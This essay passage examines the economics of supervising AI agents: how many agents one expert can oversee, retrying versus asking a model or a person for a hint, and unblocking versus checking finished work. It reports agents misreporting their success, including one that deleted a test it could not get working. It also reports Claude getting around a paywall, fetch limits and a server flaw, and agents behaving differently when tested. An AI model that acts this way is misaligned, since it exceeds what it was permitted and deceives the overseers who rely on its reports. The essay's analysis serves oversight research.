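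The fan-out also depends on the length of each intervention, which may grow because a longer run leaves more to read. The Minecraft timings allow a rough test. Between medium and hard tasks, the time the agent worked alone roughly tripled. The expert's time rose 2.4-fold with the larger model's questions and 3.8-fold with raw logs, so the fan-out rose from 13 to 16 with questions and fell from 6 to 5 with logs. Some of the expert's extra time may have come from more frequent interventions, since agents could complete far fewer of the hard tasks without help. But the comparison suggests that longer unattended work raises the fan-out only if someone or something picks out the part of the record the supervisor needs.

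How much of an agent's work the expert has to review depends on why the agent is stuck. An agent that is searching in the wrong place needs the same advice after an hour as after ten minutes. But an agent that has spent a week narrowing down hypotheses may have made its mistake on the second day, and the expert has to follow its reasoning from there.

Longer runs may also leave the supervisor with the harder problems. METR tested models on tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR used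 only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving. For now, if agents solve the checkable problems alone, a growing share of the requests that reach a person will be about which direction to take, and those are hard to answer in 79 seconds.

### A retry, a stronger model or a person

A supervisor with a stuck agent can let it try again, ask a stronger model for a hint, or write one. For an agent that has no other way forward, the options can be compared by

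cost per success = cost of the attempt, including help / chance that it succeeds

Here is an invented example in which every attempt costs $5 in computing and an expert's time costs $180 an hour.

| Option | Cost of the help | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | $0 | 10% | $50 |
| Hint from a stronger model | $1 | 25% | $24 |
| Hint from a person, 80 seconds | $4 | 60% | $15 |
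| Hint from a person, 30 minutes | $90 | 60% | $158 |

The same human hint can be the cheapest option or the most expensive, depending on how long the expert has to read before writing it. When other agents are waiting, each minute the expert spends on one also delays the rest, and the expert's wage doesn't reflect that delay.

Plain retrying needs no attention from the supervisor, and it solved about half of the failures in *VRL-Bench*, so having agents retry before they asked for help could have roughly halved the supervisor's work. But retries cost money. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Over 24 hours that is about $16 a minute, more than five times the expert's rate in the example. At that level of spending, letting all the agents go on failing for an hour would cost far more than the two minutes of a person's time it saved.

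A stronger model can advise many agents at once, so they don't have to wait in a queue for help. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this works best when the adviser has something the agent lacks, such as the correct program in *FeedbackEval*. The stronger model can also take over a run instead of advising, although in *Calibration Is Not Control* handing over selected runs worked better than handing over all of them.

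An agent that already runs on the best model can't get advice from a stronger one. A different model may still help, since Wen and colleagues found that leading models have different gaps. Someone also has to limit how often model advisers step in, because they tend to interrupt most attempts, which would waste computing and spoil some correct answers.

Models may be more useful for preparing the expert's work than for replacing it. Wang and colleagues use a questioning model for this preparation. The larger version of the model needed 35% less of the expert's time on hard tasks than the smaller one, and a slightly higher share of the tasks succeeded.

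None of these experiments compared all three options at equal cost. The evidence supports trying the options that take the least attention first: a limited number of retries, then a model with relevant information, then a person. The order should change when a failed attempt is expensive or hard to undo, or when the expert can see at a glance what is wrong.

### Guidance first, automation afterwards

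Expert time may also be more useful at some stages of a project than at others. Daull and colleagues tested this with a system in which language models specify, write, check and store small programs. The programs had to turn a scientific survey's title and abstract into a complete article. An automatic score measured how closely the outline and content matched the real article, which was hidden from the system.

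Ten young data scientists took part, and only one was an expert on language models. They could correct or redirect the models at every stage. The researchers compared four ways to divide an hour, with three runs of each.

| Hour of work | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic throughout | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Guided throughout | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Guided for 30 minutes, then automatic | 42.3 | 54.9 |
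| Guided for 50 minutes, then automatic | 46.9 | 59.2 |

Ten minutes of automatic work from scratch scored only 29.8. When those ten minutes followed 50 minutes of guidance, the final score was 17 points higher.

People helped partly by supplying facts that a model could find only by trial and error or not at all, such as which software libraries were available and where the access keys for a database were. After one participant supplied such a fact, the model wrote valid database requests on its next attempt. Once the models had this information, the automatic phase could try many versions quickly. Runs with human guidance throughout scored lower than fully automated runs, probably because people slowed the search.

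Early guidance was also risky because mistaken feedback could spread through later steps "as a snowball effect", and the system had no way to remove it from memory. The experiment didn't include a run that began automatically and received guidance later, so it can't show that guidance works better early than late. It also had only three runs of each kind and used old models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

This kind of help takes far more attention than answering a stuck agent. A person who guides the models for 30 minutes of each hour has a fan-out of 2, and one who guides them for 50 minutes has a fan-out of 1.2. The models need less guidance as the work goes on. At the programming stage, their work took up 40% of the time in the first round and 95% in later rounds. If these are shares of the total time, the fan-out rose from under 2 to 20. A supervisor with many similar projects could therefore start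 them one at a time, giving each new project close attention while the older ones run mostly on their own.

Daull and colleagues also propose a rule for dividing a limited amount of expert time. Each possible intervention *i* has a predicted benefit *S*ᵢ and takes time *t*ᵢ, and the expert has a total time *T*. The system chooses the interventions that give the largest total benefit:

maximise Σ *S*ᵢ*X*ᵢ, subject to Σ *t*ᵢ*X*ᵢ ≤ *T*

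*X*ᵢ is 1 if the expert makes that intervention and 0 if not. The rule considers only stages where the model's chance of success is below an acceptable level. This is a knapsack problem like the one about advertising channels, with minutes in place of money.

Suppose an expert has ten minutes and three stuck agents. Helping agent A takes eight minutes and raises its chance of success by 50 percentage points. Helping B takes three minutes and C takes four, and each agent's chance rises by 30 points. The expert should help B and C, for a total of 60 points in seven minutes, even though A would benefit most. In practice the benefits are hard to predict, and Daull and colleagues' own system relied on manual choices and simple rules.

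### Unblocking and checking

Scalable oversight has to work when a supervisor lacks the time or the ability to check an AI's work. Someone responsible for hundreds of tasks could judge any one of them but doesn't have time to judge them all. Other work, such as a proof of 17 million lines, is too difficult for the supervisor to judge. One common proposal is to have other AI systems criticise the work, so that a person has less to check.

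Quick unblocking helps with the shortage of time, because an expert who can restart an agent in 79 seconds can apply rare knowledge to many more tasks than one who has to read every log. The case for it would be strong if supervision involved nothing else.

A supervisor also has to check whether finished work is right, because an agent that hasn't detected its mistake won't ask for help. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to look for agents that oversold their success in real coding sessions. It found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Zhang's organisation, Transluce. In one, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. The figures leave out milder cases, since a case counted as severe only if it was blatant or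 had serious consequences.

At a rate of 1.8%, a supervisor responsible for 300 sessions a day would have about five severe cases a day. Answering requests for help faster would not help find these cases and might make them harder to find. An expert who reads the whole log to write a hint may notice a deleted test along the way, but showing the expert only the agent's question, which raises the fan-out from 5 to 16, removes that chance.

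Checking belongs in the formula too:

fan-out = time an agent works unattended / (time spent unblocking it + time spent checking its work) + 1

If the expert also spends five minutes checking each of the hard Minecraft tasks, the fan-out drops from 16 to about 4. Checking only a random tenth of them raises it to about 12. But random checks on a tenth of 300 coding sessions would catch only one severe case every two days on average. Such checks work well for estimating how often agents misreport their work, but they miss most individual cases.

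Supporters of quick unblocking can reply that it frees up time for checking. In Minecraft, well-framed questions saved the expert 231 seconds per hard task. An expert who spent all of that time on checking would still supervise about five agents, the same number as with raw logs, but would have nearly four minutes to examine each result. Supervisors might instead use the time to run more agents, because a larger number of running agents is easier to see than a caught mistake.

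The reply is stronger where checking is easy. If a computer can verify a proof or run a reliable set of tests, most of the expert's remaining work may be getting agents unstuck. In work that depends on judgement, checking can take as long as advising, and someone who can't recognise a good answer will also struggle to give a good hint, so a shortage of ability affects both jobs. As agents get better, a mistaken hint becomes more likely to replace a correct idea with a wrong one.

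### Blocks that should stand

An agent may also be stuck because someone doesn't want it to go further. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude got past such obstacles. It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

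Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude once requested a token that let it query a dashboard of vote counts from the US state of Georgia. The dashboard's data is normally sold for a fee, and nobody had authorised Claude to get it that way. The counts were public totals, and Claude didn't access or change any voter registration records.

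This agent should have stopped and asked whether someone would pay the fee. Instead, it changed its approach and got what it needed, so by the usual measure it wasn't stuck for long. An experiment that recorded only whether the task succeeded would count this as a good result, and an adviser's hint to take the same route would look excellent.

Anthropic says the incidents had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Some involved websites run by US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

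Agents may respect restrictions more often in everyday use than in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six did better in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

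This is reassuring about how often the problem occurs, but some of Anthropic's cases came from internal use, so it also happens outside tests. The effect of stating the purpose also suggests that a supervisor could try explaining what a restriction is for when assigning the task. Hsu and Arnesen tested explanations of an evaluation's purpose, not a restriction's, so this may not work as well.

A supervisor can also separate requests for knowledge from requests for permission. If the Minecraft agent can't find stone, a stronger model or anyone who knows the game can tell it to dig. If an agent can't open a paid database, another model may well know a way in, but it has no authority to approve one. When an obstacle is deliberate, the agent should therefore stop retrying or asking adviser models and send the request to a person who can grant or refuse access. The decision may take only a few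 seconds, but the person needs to know who set the restriction and why, so the agent should include that in the request instead of reporting only "I can't get the data."
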